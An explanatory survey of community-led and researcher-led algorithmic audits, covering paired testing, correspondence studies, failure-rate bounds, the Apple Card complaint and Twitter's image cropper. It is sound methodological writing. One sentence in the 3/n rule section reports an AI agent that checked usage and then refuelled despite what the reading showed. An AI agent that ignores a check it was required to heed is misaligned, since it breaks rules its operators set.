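# Community-led and researcher-led algorithmic audits: sampling, data quality and public accountability

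## What community-led and researcher-led audits are

An algorithmic audit is a study of how an algorithmic system behaves, done to judge the system and report on it. The system might rank search results, screen job applicants, set the price of a taxi ride or answer questions in a chat window. Outsiders can rarely read its code, so most auditors give it inputs and record what comes out. A test case is a single input or situation for which they record the system's behaviour.

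In *Problematic Machine Behavior*, Bandy (2021) reviewed 62 audits. A study counted as an audit if it produced evidence about a system in public use and looked for behaviour that harms or could harm people: discrimination, distortion, exploitation or misjudgement. The review excluded interviews about how people experience an algorithm, because they study the people rather than the system. It also excluded tests of simulated recommenders that nobody outside the lab uses.

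In a community-led audit, people affected by a system, or volunteers, decide what to test and collect most of the evidence. In a researcher-led audit, a small trained team sets the question, the sample and the procedure. A hybrid audit deliberately divides these decisions between a community and researchers.

### Five decisions

To judge how far an audit is community-led or researcher-led, it helps to ask who set the question, picked the test cases, collected the data, analysed them, and owned the result. Owning the result here means holding the data and deciding what to publish, when, and for what use.

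The question an audit sets out to answer deserves more suspicion than it usually gets. *Making Algorithms Public* (Geiger, Tandon and colleagues, 2024) describes how HireVue, which sells software for screening job candidates, hired an independent firm to audit its product. The firm found no bias, but HireVue had kept its most disputed features, including facial analysis, outside the audit. The firm may have done good work on the question it had, but job applicants would probably have chosen a different one.

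Most audits combine community-led and researcher-led elements. *FairFare* (Calacci, Rao and colleagues, 2025) describes a good example, a study of Uber's pay in Colorado. The study measured the "take rate", the share of a passenger's fare that the platform keeps. The table compares it with purely community-led and purely researcher-led audits.

| Decision | Community-led | Researcher-led | Calacci and colleagues |
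|---|---|---|---|
| Set the question | Affected people | Researchers | A union organiser suggested it; both sides agreed |
| Pick the test cases | Members, from what they meet or choose to try | Researchers, by a sample or script they fix beforehand | Researchers took the ride histories of drivers who joined |
| Collect the data | Members or volunteers | Trained staff or software | The union recruited drivers; the researchers' tool fetched the records |
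| Analyse the data | Members, perhaps with outside advice | Researchers | Researchers, partly following organisers' requests |
| Own the result | The group | Researchers | Researchers kept the full-access key; the union got reports |

The division was less neat than this table makes it look. The researchers approached the union first, in June 2023, when they already had a grant to support community-led audits. The union had just failed to get a transparency bill passed, and some of its organisers blamed the platforms' ability to cite internal data that nobody else had. Drivers first wanted to investigate misleading bonus offers, but these vanish after 15 to 30 seconds, often while the driver is on the road, so collecting them by screenshot would have been slow and dangerous. In late July an organiser proposed studying the take rate instead.

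The researchers then suggested putting a QR code in each car so that passengers could enter what they had paid. Union members immediately saw that a passenger might complain and Uber might cut the driver off, so the team switched to Argyle, a service that retrieves work records from a driver's account with the driver's permission. The union recruited 45 drivers, whose accounts yielded 76,625 usable rides. One of the researchers was also a part-time organiser with the union, and another drove part-time for Uber, so it is hard to attribute some of the decisions to either the researchers or the union.

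The drivers did not do the statistical analysis or have access to the full dataset, though each could see a summary of their own rides and ask for their data to be deleted. But they stopped the use of a method that could have led to them losing their jobs. Classifying audits by who ran the analysis would miss this influence.

### Ways of getting evidence

Who leads an audit does not determine its technique, although some techniques suit one approach better. A sock puppet is an automated account that imitates a user, which lets researchers control the data the system receives. Researchers now use language models to operate such accounts, and *Using AI Agents to Automate Black-Box Audits of Personalization Algorithms at Scale* (2026) describes a design that bases the accounts' personas on survey data. However, *Tackling the Algorithmic Control Crisis* (2025) points out that without a comparison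 with real users, nobody can tell whether the effect holds outside the artificial profiles.

A panel is a group that researchers recruit to resemble a defined population, such as a country's adult internet users. In a panel audit, real people use the system, but the researchers still control who takes part.

In data donation, people hand over records of their own use of a system for study, as the Colorado drivers did. *MonitrLLM* (2026) presents a version for chatbots, in which people contribute their conversations and describe what they were trying to do and how they thought it went.

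A volunteer report is an account that one person chooses to send of something the system did. One example is the complaint that the Apple Card had given a wife a far lower credit limit than her husband. Such a report can alert auditors to a problem they had not thought of, but it does not include how many times nothing went wrong.

"Crowdsourcing" has different meanings in this literature. Bandy uses it for audits in which researchers hire end users to test an algorithm, while Calacci and colleagues use it for drivers who volunteer their records through a union. Participants in the first kind may have made no decisions about the audit, so a crowdsourced audit can still be entirely researcher-led.

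### From self-surveys to fictitious applicants

Algorithm audits grew out of civil-rights audits of housing and employment, as *Data Patching* (2026) briefly describes. Frances Cherry and Marc Bendick's chapter in Gaddis's *Audit Studies* (2018) gives the fullest account of the role communities played in those earlier audits. Cherry and Bendick say they want more community involvement, which may have influenced their history.

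In the 1940s the sociologist Charles Johnson and his colleagues at Fisk University developed the community self-survey. Residents gathered information about race relations in their own town, and Fisk analysed it and published statistical reports. The Commission on Community Interrelations, a research body of the American Jewish Congress, wanted to give residents a larger role. In 1951 its researcher Claire Selltiz and the housing activist Margot Haas Wormser published a manual for surveys in which citizens would take part in, and be responsible for, every phase. One of the manual's methods was the paired test, in which two people who differ in race but are otherwise as alike as possible ask for the same thing, and the investigators compare how each is treated.

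Selltiz and Wormser tried the approach in a small, segregated New Jersey town they called "Northtown". The local committee accepted random sampling, parallel interviews with minority and non-minority residents, and publication with a programme of action, but rejected the paired tests. Members could not agree on whether to observe people's conduct at all, whether to use the data for legal purposes, or how far to embarrass local employers in public. Rumours that Communists were behind the study added to the difficulties.

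The Northtown committee accepted random sampling but, for political reasons, refused the most direct measurement available. This is evidence against the view that community control simply means less careful methods.

In June 1950 a citizens' committee in Manhattan used paired tests to audit 62 restaurants. Selltiz designed the study, trained the testers and analysed the data. No restaurant refused service to testers of colour, but staff gave them worse tables and poorer service, which interviews could easily have missed. The committee then sought pledges of equal treatment from owners and unions and distributed 10,000 pamphlets. A second audit in 1952 found significantly less discrimination, but New York had strengthened its enforcement just beforehand, so nobody can say how much of the change the committee caused. Unlike in the manual's ideal, a specialist had taken over the design and analysis,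 but the citizens still used the findings for their own purpose.

During the following decades, local fair housing groups used paired tests to check complaints against landlords and agents. In 1977 the US Department of Housing and Urban Development (HUD) used the method nationwide. For HUD's *Measuring Racial Discrimination in American Housing Markets* (1979), matched pairs of testers, about 300 white and 300 Black people in all, answered newspaper advertisements for homes in 40 metropolitan areas. Local groups helped to recruit and train them. The study's 3,264 tests showed widespread discrimination in both sales and rentals.

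HUD gained an estimate of prevalence, meaning how often a behaviour occurs in a defined population of uses. A complaint file can't supply that, because it holds only the encounters that somebody found suspicious. The local groups were now helping to carry out a study that a federal department had commissioned, so they seem to have had less say over the research question. But people still went through the encounters themselves, and fair housing organisations continued to use tests in court. The Supreme Court confirmed in 1982 that these organisations and their testers could sue.

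A bigger change was the correspondence study, in which researchers send out written applications from fictitious people. British researchers had done this as early as 1969, sending 256 applications to 128 job postings, but Bertrand and Mullainathan (2004) made the method famous with *Are Emily and Greg More Employable than Lakisha and Jamal?* They had three objections to live testers. Two people are never identical, however well researchers match their height, clothes and interview style. Testers also know what the study is for, and may behave differently as a result. Finally, testers are so expensive that researchers can afford only a few pairs, so one bad match can skew the result.

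They solved this by assigning names to résumés at random. They adapted real résumés and chose names that Massachusetts birth certificates showed to be much more common among one racial group than the other. They also asked people in public places in Chicago which race each name suggested, and dropped names that people did not associate with the intended race. Then they answered over 1,300 job advertisements in Boston and Chicago with nearly 5,000 résumés, typically four for each advertisement. Because the names were random, the gap in responses had to come from the names.

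Applicants with White-sounding names had to send about 10 résumés to get one callback, while those with African-American-sounding names had to send about 15. For the same number of résumés, the White-sounding names got 50% more callbacks.

This audit is at the researcher-led end of the spectrum on all five decisions. Nobody who had suffered discrimination needed to take part, and there were no testers who could have influenced the result. A group of volunteers very likely could not have matched that level of control.

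Cherry and Bendick list four things that had become rare since 2000 as audits moved in this direction: human testers, attention to how discrimination feels, partnerships with community groups, and aims beyond academic publication. Their concern about the loss of human testers is partly about accuracy. A study that stops at the callback understates discrimination because it misses employers who interview a diverse group and then hire only White applicants. Attention to how discrimination feels matters in courtrooms and legislatures because human testers, unlike fictitious applicants, can testify there.

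Many paper studies send each employer a single application and compare averages, which shows that discrimination exists somewhere in the sample but not which employers discriminated. Cherry and Bendick call this "a villainy without villains", and they think community groups would often decline to support such studies because the groups want someone to confront. The criticism does not fit Bertrand and Mullainathan's study very well, since each employer in it usually received several résumés.

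Control was only part of the reason participation declined. Cherry and Bendick write that scholars were already leaving community research in the 1950s, when anti-communism made such work risky on campus, their disciplines had begun to reward laboratory experiments and mathematical models, and Kurt Lewin, the psychologist who had founded the Commission, was dead. Later work also suggests that a study can combine control with participation. In 2006 and 2007 a restaurant workers' organisation in New York recruited 37 volunteer testers, mostly from its own members, trained them in pairs and sent them to apply for jobs as servers in expensive restaurants. Testers of colour were 55% as likely as their White partners to get an offer. Bendick worked on that study, so he is not a neutral judge of it, but it used matched pairs and standard résumés to answer a question the community wanted answered.

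### The trade-off

*Algorithmic Auditing and Social Justice* (2021), by Vecchione, Barocas and Levy, applies the lessons of this history to software. It argues that community-led audits can find cases that outside experts overlook and can mobilise the people who take part, but that they are less controlled, have less systematic sampling and run a greater risk of poor data.

Community-led audits rely on the idea that people who use a system every day, in their own circumstances, run into things that a test designer would not think to try. *Who Does What in AI Auditing?* (2026) treats this as an established finding of research on everyday users. For example, the public tested Twitter's image cropper for more kinds of bias than the original complaint had raised. In *Whose Knowledge Counts?* (2026), a study with educators in Hawai'i, local context affected which outputs participants found concerning,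 so an outsider could have seen nothing wrong with the same output.

Auditors compare their participants with the reference population, which is everyone who uses or is subject to the system. For a claim about Uber drivers in Colorado, that population is all of the state's Uber drivers. The union found its 45 drivers through its email list, a WhatsApp group and visits to the local airport. If drivers found in these ways work different hours or routes from the rest, the take rate could come out too high or too low. This is selection bias, error that arises because the people who take part, or the cases they send, differ from those left out. Having data on 76,625 rides does not remove this bias, because all the rides come from the same 45 drivers.

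The worry about data quality applies much less to that audit. Before seeing their own figures, the drivers guessed on average that Uber took 55% of the fare, but their records showed 33%. An audit based on their impressions would have greatly overstated Uber's share. This one used account records, and the researchers had checked a few of those against rides they took themselves. So the weaknesses that Vecchione, Barocas and Levy group together need not occur together, and each may depend on a different one of the five decisions.

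They argued their claim from history and examples and did not measure it. Measuring it would mean something like running two audits of the same system over the same period, one community-led and one researcher-led, then counting the distinct problems each found and checking both sets of figures against a trusted record. It would also require a way to tell whether the community group did better because it knew more about the system or because it had more people looking.

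## Deciding what the audit must show

A loose sample ruins some audits and does no harm to others, depending on what the auditors want to claim. There are four kinds of claim to keep apart:

- existence: the system has failed in a certain way at least once
- prevalence: how often it fails in that way
- disparity: the failure, or the bad outcome, falls more on one group than another
- cause: what makes it happen

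In an audit of Uber's pay in Colorado, a single ride record could prove that the company once kept more than half of a fare. Auditors need a representative sample of all rides to say how often this happens, and comparable records from other drivers to say that Uber keeps more from one group. To explain why, they have to change one factor at a time and observe the result, or see the pricing rules.

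### One failure and 300 clean tests

One well-documented case is enough to show that a problem exists, so a volunteer with a good screenshot can do this as well as a research team. The documentation should let other people check the input, output and settings, and ideally reproduce the result. Settings can become a point of dispute. *Algorithmic Auditing and Social Justice* recounts how the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) showed that Amazon's face recognition product wrongly matched 28 members of Congress to police mugshots. Amazon objected that the ACLU had not used the 99% confidence threshold it recommended for public safety work. The ACLU replied that it had used 80% because that was the product's default. Both sides agreed that the matches had happened but disagreed about whether they counted as a failure in normal use.

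Tests that find no failures are harder to interpret. Suppose researchers pick 300 uses of a system at random and none fails. If the true failure rate were 1%, the chance of this result would be 0.99 multiplied by itself 300 times, or about 4.9%. If the rate were 2%, the chance would be only about 0.2%, so the researchers can rule out that rate. If the rate were 0.5%, the chance would be 22%, so the result would not be surprising.

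By convention, researchers use a 95% upper bound, which is the highest failure rate that would still produce a clean run 5% of the time. For n tests, it is the value of p that solves (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, and when n is above about 30 this is very close to 3/n. So 300 clean tests are compatible with a failure rate of about 1%, which would mean 10,000 failures a day in a system with a million daily uses. Getting the bound down to one in 1,000 takes 3,000 clean tests. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) explained the 3/n rule to fellow surgeons in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, because some were reporting operations with no complications as if the risk were zero.

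An audit can prove that a problem exists while also giving evidence that it is less common than feared. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, works out how far a test result should shift belief between two possible failure rates, such as 1% and 0.5%. In 520 tests, a 1% rate would produce about five failures, so a run with no failures favours the lower rate by about 14 to 1. A run with exactly one failure proves that the problem exists, but it also favours the lower rate, by about 7 to 1.

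Clean runs do less to distinguish between failure rates as failures get rarer. If the possible rates are one in 1,000 and one in 2,000, 520 clean tests shift the odds by only about 1.3 to 1 in favour of the lower rate. A single reproduced case can show that a system is capable of a failure, but no number of clean tests can rule that out.

The 3/n rule also assumes that the tests are independent. *Organising Trajectory Evidence for Language-Model Agent Assurance* (2026) examines records of AI agents, which are language models that carry out tasks in several steps. No agent broke a particular rule in 456 runs, which would put the upper bound at 0.66% if the runs were independent. But those runs covered only 114 different tasks, and repeats of the same task tend to have the same result. Counting tasks instead of runs raises the bound to 2.6%. The bound also applies only to the failure as the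 auditors worded it. Another rule required agents to check usage before refuelling. None of the 181 relevant runs broke it, but in one of them the agent checked usage and then refuelled despite what the reading showed.

Finally, the tests have to resemble real use. If researchers write 300 prompts themselves, the bound applies only to prompts like theirs. Members of an affected community may well know more about real use than the researchers do, so they can improve a prevalence study without running it.

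Auditors can't get a rate by counting complaints, because complaints leave out the uses that went well. Drug safety has the same problem. According to *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, regulatory guidance advises companies not to estimate the frequency of a side effect from spontaneous reports, even when those reports are the only way it came to light. The guidance recommends using 3/n instead, where n is the number of patients studied. A large body of reports can still support other inferences.

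### Paired and unpaired tests

To show a disparity between two groups, auditors need results for both, collected in the same way. In a paired test, the same decision-maker deals with both matched applicants. In an unpaired test, each decision-maker deals with only one applicant, and the researchers compare the groups' averages.

Suppose researchers write to 2,000 employers, half under a White-sounding name and half under a Black-sounding one, and get 300 callbacks for the White-sounding name and 200 for the other. If the names were assigned at random, a gap that large is strong evidence of discrimination. But it could mean that a tenth of employers turn away Black applicants they would otherwise have called, or that nearly all employers are slightly less likely to call them. Because the test is unpaired, meaning each employer saw only one name, it can't identify which employers discriminated.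 Cherry and Bendick complain of this "villainy without villains" in Gaddis's collection. Researchers accept the drawback because unpaired tests are less likely to arouse suspicion and can sometimes detect smaller gaps, as *Algorithmic Auditing and Social Justice* notes.

A single pair of matched applications can't show that a particular employer discriminates, because an employer who calls back only one of two equal candidates may have chosen at random. Identifying employers that discriminate requires testing each one repeatedly. *Audits as Evidence* (2019) reanalysed three earlier studies and found that about ten applications per employer were enough to identify a worthwhile share of the discriminating ones, provided that the analysis also used the pattern across all employers.

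A large audit can identify individual companies that discriminate if it is designed to. For *Systemic Discrimination Among Large U.S. Employers* (2021), Kline, Rose and Walters sent more than 83,000 fictitious applications to 108 of the largest US companies. Distinctively Black names lowered the chance of a reply by 2.1 percentage points on average, but the worst fifth of companies accounted for nearly half of the lost contacts. The researchers identified 23 companies as discriminating, using a standard under which they would expect about one to be wrongly included.

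Audits of software largely avoid this difficulty because they usually examine one known system that can be tested repeatedly. A community group can therefore identify whom to confront more easily than it could in an audit of 2,000 employers.

### Different treatment, different outcomes and causes

Paired tests were designed to detect what US law calls disparate treatment, where two people who are otherwise the same get different decisions because of their sex or race. US law also recognises disparate impact, where a rule that looks neutral leaves one group worse off.

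A lending model that never receives an applicant's sex could pass every paired test that changes only the sex on the form. It could still give women lower credit limits on average, for instance by setting higher limits for people who have a mortgage in their own name. RAND's *Did No One Audit the Apple Card Algorithm?* (2019) calls the defence that a lender does not know applicants' sex "fairness through unawareness", and points out that leaving the information out does not make a model unbiased. Other inputs can reveal a person's sex. Amazon abandoned a recruitment tool that marked down résumés containing phrases such as "women's chess club captain".

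An audit of outcomes examines real people, who differ in many ways, so its result depends on which people it includes. A model that treats men and women alike in one set of applicants may not do so in another. Besides criticising the HireVue audit's narrow scope, *Algorithmic Auditing and Social Justice* therefore faults the auditors for reporting no bias without describing the data they had used.

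Auditors also have to decide which differences between groups to adjust for. If they compare only women and men with the same income and credit history, they may remove the disadvantage that people are complaining about. If they adjust for nothing, the company can reply that the groups differed in relevant ways. Auditors must also choose which outcome to compare. The news organisation ProPublica found that COMPAS, a tool that predicts whether defendants will reoffend, wrongly labelled Black defendants high-risk almost twice as often as comparable others. Geiger and colleagues include this among the audits that did not end the dispute, in part because people held contradictory definitions of fairness. Statistics can't determine which definition to use. Affected people have a strong claim to a say in that choice, and they need to have it before the analysis starts.

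The best evidence of causation comes from randomly varying one factor and keeping the rest the same, as Bertrand and Mullainathan did with the names on résumés. Even their design could not show what employers were thinking when they read the names. Researchers usually have to design such a test, but volunteers can carry out tasks that researchers assign at random.

The cause may also lie outside the software. Geiger and colleagues cite two statisticians who found it hard to make a biased coin for their students, because the bias usually comes from how someone throws it. An audit of the coin would miss this, just as an audit of a risk score could miss a judge who follows the score for some defendants and ignores it for others.

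### The Apple Card complaint

On 7 November 2019 the software developer David Heinemeier Hansson began posting on Twitter about the Apple Card, a credit card Apple had launched that August. Goldman Sachs made the lending decisions. His credit limit was 20 times that of his wife, Jamie, though they filed joint tax returns and lived in a community-property state, where spouses jointly own most of what they acquire during marriage. He attributed the difference to sex discrimination. In *About the Apple Card* (2019), Jamie Heinemeier Hansson wrote that staff had told her "It's just the algorithm", and that she had no debts, had never paid late and had a higher credit score than her husband.

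Dozens of people replied with similar stories, as Telford (2019) reported in *Apple Card algorithm sparks gender bias allegations against Goldman Sachs*. One of them was Apple's co-founder Steve Wozniak, whose credit limit was ten times his wife's. Two days after the first post, New York's financial regulator announced an investigation.

For its *Report on Apple Card Investigation* (2021), staff at the New York State Department of Financial Services read several thousand pages of records, met Apple and Goldman Sachs, and interviewed people who had complained. They also used regression to analyse Goldman's data on nearly 400,000 New York applicants, covering the period from the card's launch to the first complaints. Regression estimates the gap between groups after allowing for other recorded differences.

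The Department found no evidence of disparate treatment or disparate impact. Women and men with equivalent credit characteristics had similar outcomes. It also asked Goldman to explain its decision on each person who had complained to the Department, and in every case the bank identified lawful factors such as credit score, debt or missed payments. Spouses who shared their finances often had different credit records, for example because only one was named on the mortgage.

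The Department did criticise the companies' customer service and lack of transparency. Customers had to wait six months to appeal against their credit terms, and Goldman, under pressure to launch by a set date, seemed unprepared for customers who were surprised by its decisions. Within days of the complaints, Goldman had dropped the waiting period and raised both women's limits to match their husbands'.

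The posts showed that a couple with shared finances could get very different limits and no explanation, and the Department's criticisms support the point about the missing explanation. The posts did not prove even one case of sex discrimination, because Goldman also looked at each applicant's own credit history, so the spouses were not a matched pair. RAND nonetheless called the thread "a rather tidy example of an algorithm audit", on the grounds that the spouses had the same assets and got different results.

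The posts could not establish prevalence or disparity either, since people whose wives had received the higher limit had little reason to join in. *The Apple Card's Algorithm Goes Both Ways on Women's Credit Limits* (Wieczner and Morris, 2019) describes one such couple. Wieczner had a limit of $20,000, and when her husband applied he got $7,500, although their credit scores were almost identical. She suggested that the algorithm might give weight to individual income or to credit history in a person's own name, either of which could work against married women. She did not conclude that the card favoured women. Her suggestion is a causal claim, which a handful of couples could not test.

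The regulator's evidence was far stronger, but it has gaps. The report does not list the characteristics that the regression controlled for, or explain how staff identified applicants' sex, which Goldman said it did not know when people applied. New York is not a community-property state, so the couple who started the affair were probably not in the data. Most importantly, a finding about people with equivalent credit characteristics does not show whether women as a whole got lower limits. The Department acknowledged that lawful credit scoring can perpetuate past discrimination, but testing for that would require a different comparison from the one it published.

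To go beyond existence, the people posting would have needed one of the other designs in this table.

| Claim | Evidence needed | Suitable design | Who can supply it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Existence | One case that others can check | Documented report or targeted test | Community or researchers |
| Prevalence | A random sample or full record of a defined set of uses, including those that went well | Random tests, or analysis of complete records | Usually researchers or regulators; a community can help define real use |
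| Disparity | Results for both groups, collected in the same way | Repeated paired tests for different treatment; representative records for different outcomes | Trained community testers or researchers for pairs; usually researchers or regulators for records |
| Cause | One factor changed while the rest stay the same, or access to the system's inputs and rules | Randomised experiment or inside investigation | Usually researchers or regulators; volunteers can carry out assigned tests |

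## Choosing the test cases

In every audit, somebody has to choose which inputs to test, because nobody can test them all. An image search engine accepts any phrase in any language, and a photo-cropping tool accepts any photo.

Users mostly start from experience. When they see an output that looks wrong, they change something about the input and look again. Researchers usually start from a hypothesis, for instance that a tool crops out people with darker skin, and from a sampling frame, the list or collection they draw their test cases from. To test that hypothesis, they could draw from a photo archive that records people's race and gender.

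Test cases chosen by researchers and those chosen by users both leave gaps. Lam, Gordon and colleagues (2022) point out in *End-User Audits* that experts can test only the hypotheses they think of, so the team built a system to guide ordinary users through an audit. But users rarely investigate an output that looks normal to them.

### How users look for problems

Researchers coined the term "everyday algorithm auditing" for people investigating a system while using it. *Participation and Division of Labor in User-Driven Algorithm Audits* (2023) notes that these people may not share a goal, or even have an explicit one.

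For *Toward User-Driven Algorithm Auditing* (2022), DeVos, Dhabalia and colleagues recruited 23 people in late 2020 to find out where users get their ideas. They interviewed each person while they searched Google Images, then asked them to keep a two-week diary of potentially harmful algorithmic behaviour. Later, small groups met to discuss some of the diary reports.

The researchers began the interviews with searches they expected to give biased results, such as "librarian" and "wedding". Participants generally noticed the expected biases, along with others the researchers had not had in mind. For example, many remarked on the lack of disabled people in the wedding pictures.

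When participants had to come up with their own searches, they drew on their lives. One tried "gamer" after conversations with a partner who played video games. Another searched for a maid because of the film *The Help*, and a computer science student expected "computer scientist" to bring up mostly men. Google's suggestions also gave them ideas. One participant typed "nagging" and repeatedly saw "wife" come up.

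Twenty-two people sent in 160 diary reports of problems. They came across 74 of the problems in everyday use and found the other 86 by actively searching. That split probably overstates how much people search unprompted, since the researchers asked participants to look for problems and paid them $5 per report, up to $30.

Experience also led participants to pass over some results. One looked at image results for "beautiful woman" and decided that every race was represented, while others who ran the same search saw little diversity. Seven participants used search results as evidence about the world. One of them saw mostly women in a set of results and concluded that the field must be predominantly female, which would leave no reason to report the result.

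The make-up of the group matters for the same reason. DeVos and her colleagues invited every man who filled in their questionnaire but still had half as many men as women. Nobody who described themselves as very conservative expressed interest. If users get their ideas from experience, the experiences missing from the group are probably missing from the test cases too.

### Twitter's image cropper

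Both users and researchers tested the tool that Twitter used to crop photos for previews. Twitter had trained a model on eye-tracking data to score each point in a photo for saliency, meaning how likely people are to look at it. The tool placed the crop around the highest-scoring point.

In September 2020 Twitter users began posting examples in which the site's image cropper showed a lighter-skinned person and cut out a darker-skinned one. The most famous test image was a strip 583 pixels wide and 3,000 high, with Barack Obama at one end, Senator Mitch McConnell at the other and white space in between. Twitter's preview showed McConnell. Other users then tried their own pictures and posted evidence for and against each other's theories.

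The strip was a clever test case because the cropper could show only one of the two men, but few people post photos of that shape. Prabhu, Whaley and Birhane, in *Auditing saliency cropping algorithms*, later ran it through two rival tools. Google's would have shown Obama, while Apple's gave its highest score to a point on McConnell's red tie.

One user objected at the time that single examples couldn't show a systematic pattern. Another ran 92 trials with portraits from the Chicago Face Database, a research collection of standardised photographs, and the crop selected Black faces more often than white ones. With 92 trials, the margin of error is about 10 percentage points either way, so this test could have detected a large bias but not a modest one.

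Twitter's own researchers then ran a much larger test, reported in *Image Cropping on Twitter* (Yee, Tantipongpipat and Mishra, 2021). They collected celebrity photos from Wikidata, a public database that records people's gender and ethnic group, and compared Black women, Black men, white women and white men. For each of the six possible pairings, they joined a random photo from each group side by side and recorded which person had the highest-scoring point, repeating this 10,000 times per pairing.

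They measured fairness by demographic parity, which means that when a picture contains one person from each of two groups, the crop should go to each group about half the time. Women got the crop clearly more often than men, and white people somewhat more often than Black people. When the picture paired a white woman with a Black man, the crop went to the woman 63.5% of the time.

The margin of error of one percentage point accounts only for chance in which photos were drawn from this collection. The collection had 213 photos of white women, so each photo appeared about 47 times in 10,000 draws. As with the Colorado rides, the large number makes the much smaller one easy to miss. The people in the photos were also mostly Western celebrities, who may not look or pose like the people in ordinary users' pictures.

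Yee and her colleagues found that the results also depended on how they assembled the pictures. When they scored each photo separately and compared the scores afterwards, the gap between white and Black men reversed, and the gap between white and Black women shrank. Women still scored higher than men. The researchers speculated that contrast might be one reason, since most of the photos had dark backgrounds, which make light skin stand out. They noted that the 92-trial test, which used white backgrounds, had produced the opposite result.

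Results from Prabhu and colleagues made that explanation less convincing. They used the Chicago portraits again, but in the tall format of the Obama and McConnell strip, with all faces the same size. Despite the white backgrounds, the algorithm selected the white face in 1,395 of the 2,000 pictures (70%) that paired a Black person with a white one. It selected the white woman over the Black man in 448 of 500 pictures (90%), compared with 63.5% in Twitter's collection.

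Three tests of the same company's cropper produced three different results on race, one in the opposite direction from the other two. Prabhu and colleagues say they could easily change the results "radically" by altering the picture's shape, lighting or background. They warn that someone could use this to support whatever story they liked.

The rule for placing the crop probably made the problem worse. Several faces in a photo may have almost the same score, but the software always crops to the one with the highest. A tiny difference in scores decides who appears, and everyone who uploads that photo gets the same crop. Yee and colleagues call this "argmax bias", after the mathematical operation of picking the largest value. It would help explain why small changes to a picture could change which face is chosen.

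Auditors of such a system should choose their test cases before they see any results. They should also test several versions of the pictures and report the range of results, as Twitter's team did when it rescaled the photos and scored them separately. Volunteers and researchers should both follow these practices, since either can be tempted to keep the version that best supports their point.

### Crops centred on women's bodies

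Users also complained that the cropper sometimes showed a woman's chest or legs and left out her head. They suspected it had learned the "male gaze", a term for depicting women as sexual objects for men to look at. Twitter's team and Prabhu's both investigated and got very different numbers.

| | Yee and colleagues | Prabhu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Photos | 100 of women and 100 of men, drawn at random from the eligible celebrity photos | 336 of women, from seven albums of red-carpet and similar events |
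| Shape | Height at least 1.25 times width | Height at least 1.25 times width |
| Other conditions | More than one area with a high saliency score | Whole body visible, in front of a backdrop covered in logos |
| What counted | A crop that was not on the head | A crop that the researchers judged by eye to resemble the male gaze |
| Result | No more than 3 in 100 for either gender | 138 of 336, or 41% |

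Chance can't explain a difference this large. With 3 failures in 100, the true failure rate among photos like Twitter's could plausibly be as high as 8 or 9%, which is still far below 41%.

The two teams largely agreed about what went wrong in the bad crops. Twitter's team found that the highest-scoring point was on something like a jersey number or a badge, while Prabhu's team found it on a sponsor's logo, an event logo or a fashion accessory. The photos users had complained about came from events such as the Emmys and the ESPYs (a sports awards show), where celebrities pose in front of walls of logos. Prabhu's team noticed this and collected more photos of the same kind. Twitter's team drew from a broader collection and would have come across such backdrops only by chance.

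The choice of images is therefore very likely the main reason for the difference. Prabhu's albums support this, because the rate ranged from 19% for one Emmy album to 79% for one ESPY album, with the same cropper and the same conditions for including a photo. But the two teams also counted slightly different things and may have used different crop shapes. Settling the matter would require removing the logos from the red-carpet photos and running the cropper again, which neither team did.

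The high failure rate depended on both Twitter's model and the logo-covered backdrops in the photos. Apple's tool centred on the face in all 336 photos, and Google's cut into the face in only three.

Both results can be true of the same website. Suppose that 2% of the tall photos of women on Twitter had a logo backdrop, and that 41% of those were cropped badly, compared with 3% of the rest. The overall rate would be 0.02 × 41% + 0.98 × 3%, or about 3.8%. A random sample of 100 photos would include about two with logos, so the researchers could easily conclude that there was little wrong with the cropping. The 41% rate would be more useful than the overall rate to a woman who often appears at sponsored events.

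However, the 41% does not establish a disparity, because Prabhu's team tested no photos of men. Twitter's team did test men, found the same pattern for both genders, and concluded that the model probably had not learned the male gaze as such. Yee and colleagues add that the crops can still be harmful, because people who see a picture of a woman's body without her head know nothing about jersey numbers or saliency scores, and they see it in the context of a long history of treating women as objects.

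The users deserve much of the credit for the 41% figure because their posts showed which photos were worth testing. The researchers then measured how often the algorithm got those photos wrong. A purely random sample would have needed to be very large to contain enough such photos.

### The bias bounty

By the summer of 2021 Twitter had stopped using saliency to crop photos, but it invited the public to keep testing the old model. In what it called the industry's first algorithmic bias bounty, Twitter offered cash prizes for identifying harms that its own study had not found (Twitter, 2021). It shared the model and the cropping code, and anyone with an account on the security platform HackerOne could enter. Entrants had from 30 July to 6 August to choose their own test cases and build an assessment.

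Bogdan Kulynych, a doctoral student, won with artificial faces that he altered step by step to raise their saliency scores. The changes that worked made the faces slimmer, younger and more stereotypically feminine, with lighter or warmer skin. The team HALT AI came second by showing that the cropper tended to cut older and disabled people out of photos. Roya Pakzad took third place with memes that had the same text in English and Arabic, in which the crop favoured the English. Another prize-winning entry showed that the cropper favoured emoji with lighter skin.

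Twitter's comparison of four groups could not have found most of these problems because it had no category for age, weight, disability or script. The researchers had also dropped any group with fewer than 100 photos. This removed Asian people from the main results, although a preliminary test suggested that the algorithm cropped to them more often than to either Black or white people.

Pakzad's entry is a good example of a test case drawn from experience. People who read both scripts see bilingual memes all the time, but an English-speaking team working from a database of celebrity portraits would have little reason to think of them. Still, the bounty differed considerably from an audit by ordinary users. Running the model on generated faces takes technical skill, and the entrants had the code, unlike the people who posted in September 2020.

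The entries are mainly evidence that problems exist. Entrants were competing for prizes, so they had an incentive to look where problems seemed likely and submit the clearest ones they found. The number of winning entries also can't show how many problems were left.

### What lay people added and missed in search rankings

Researchers rarely know what an audit has missed, because nobody has a full list of a system's faults. Rezk, Di Campli San Vito and colleagues (2026), in *All Eyes on the Ranker*, avoided this problem by planting a fault. In November and December 2025, they held three workshops at the University of Glasgow with 21 people recruited through posters and mailing lists on campus.

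Participants used a search engine that the researchers had built over a copy of Wikipedia. It could rank results in two ways. BM25 matches the words in the query, so "famous doctor" brought up pages that merely contained those words. MonoT5, a neural network, reorders BM25's top 100 results by meaning, which brought up biographies of doctors.

On a standard relevance measure from 0 to 1, MonoT5 scored 1 for the query about famous doctors and BM25 scored 0.09. Participants also thought MonoT5 was better, but they noticed that the doctors it returned were mostly male, European and dead. They asked where the articles came from and how the system defined fame. They also wanted a way to report bad results. One participant compared the engine's filters to "adding tape" over a problem that had started much earlier.

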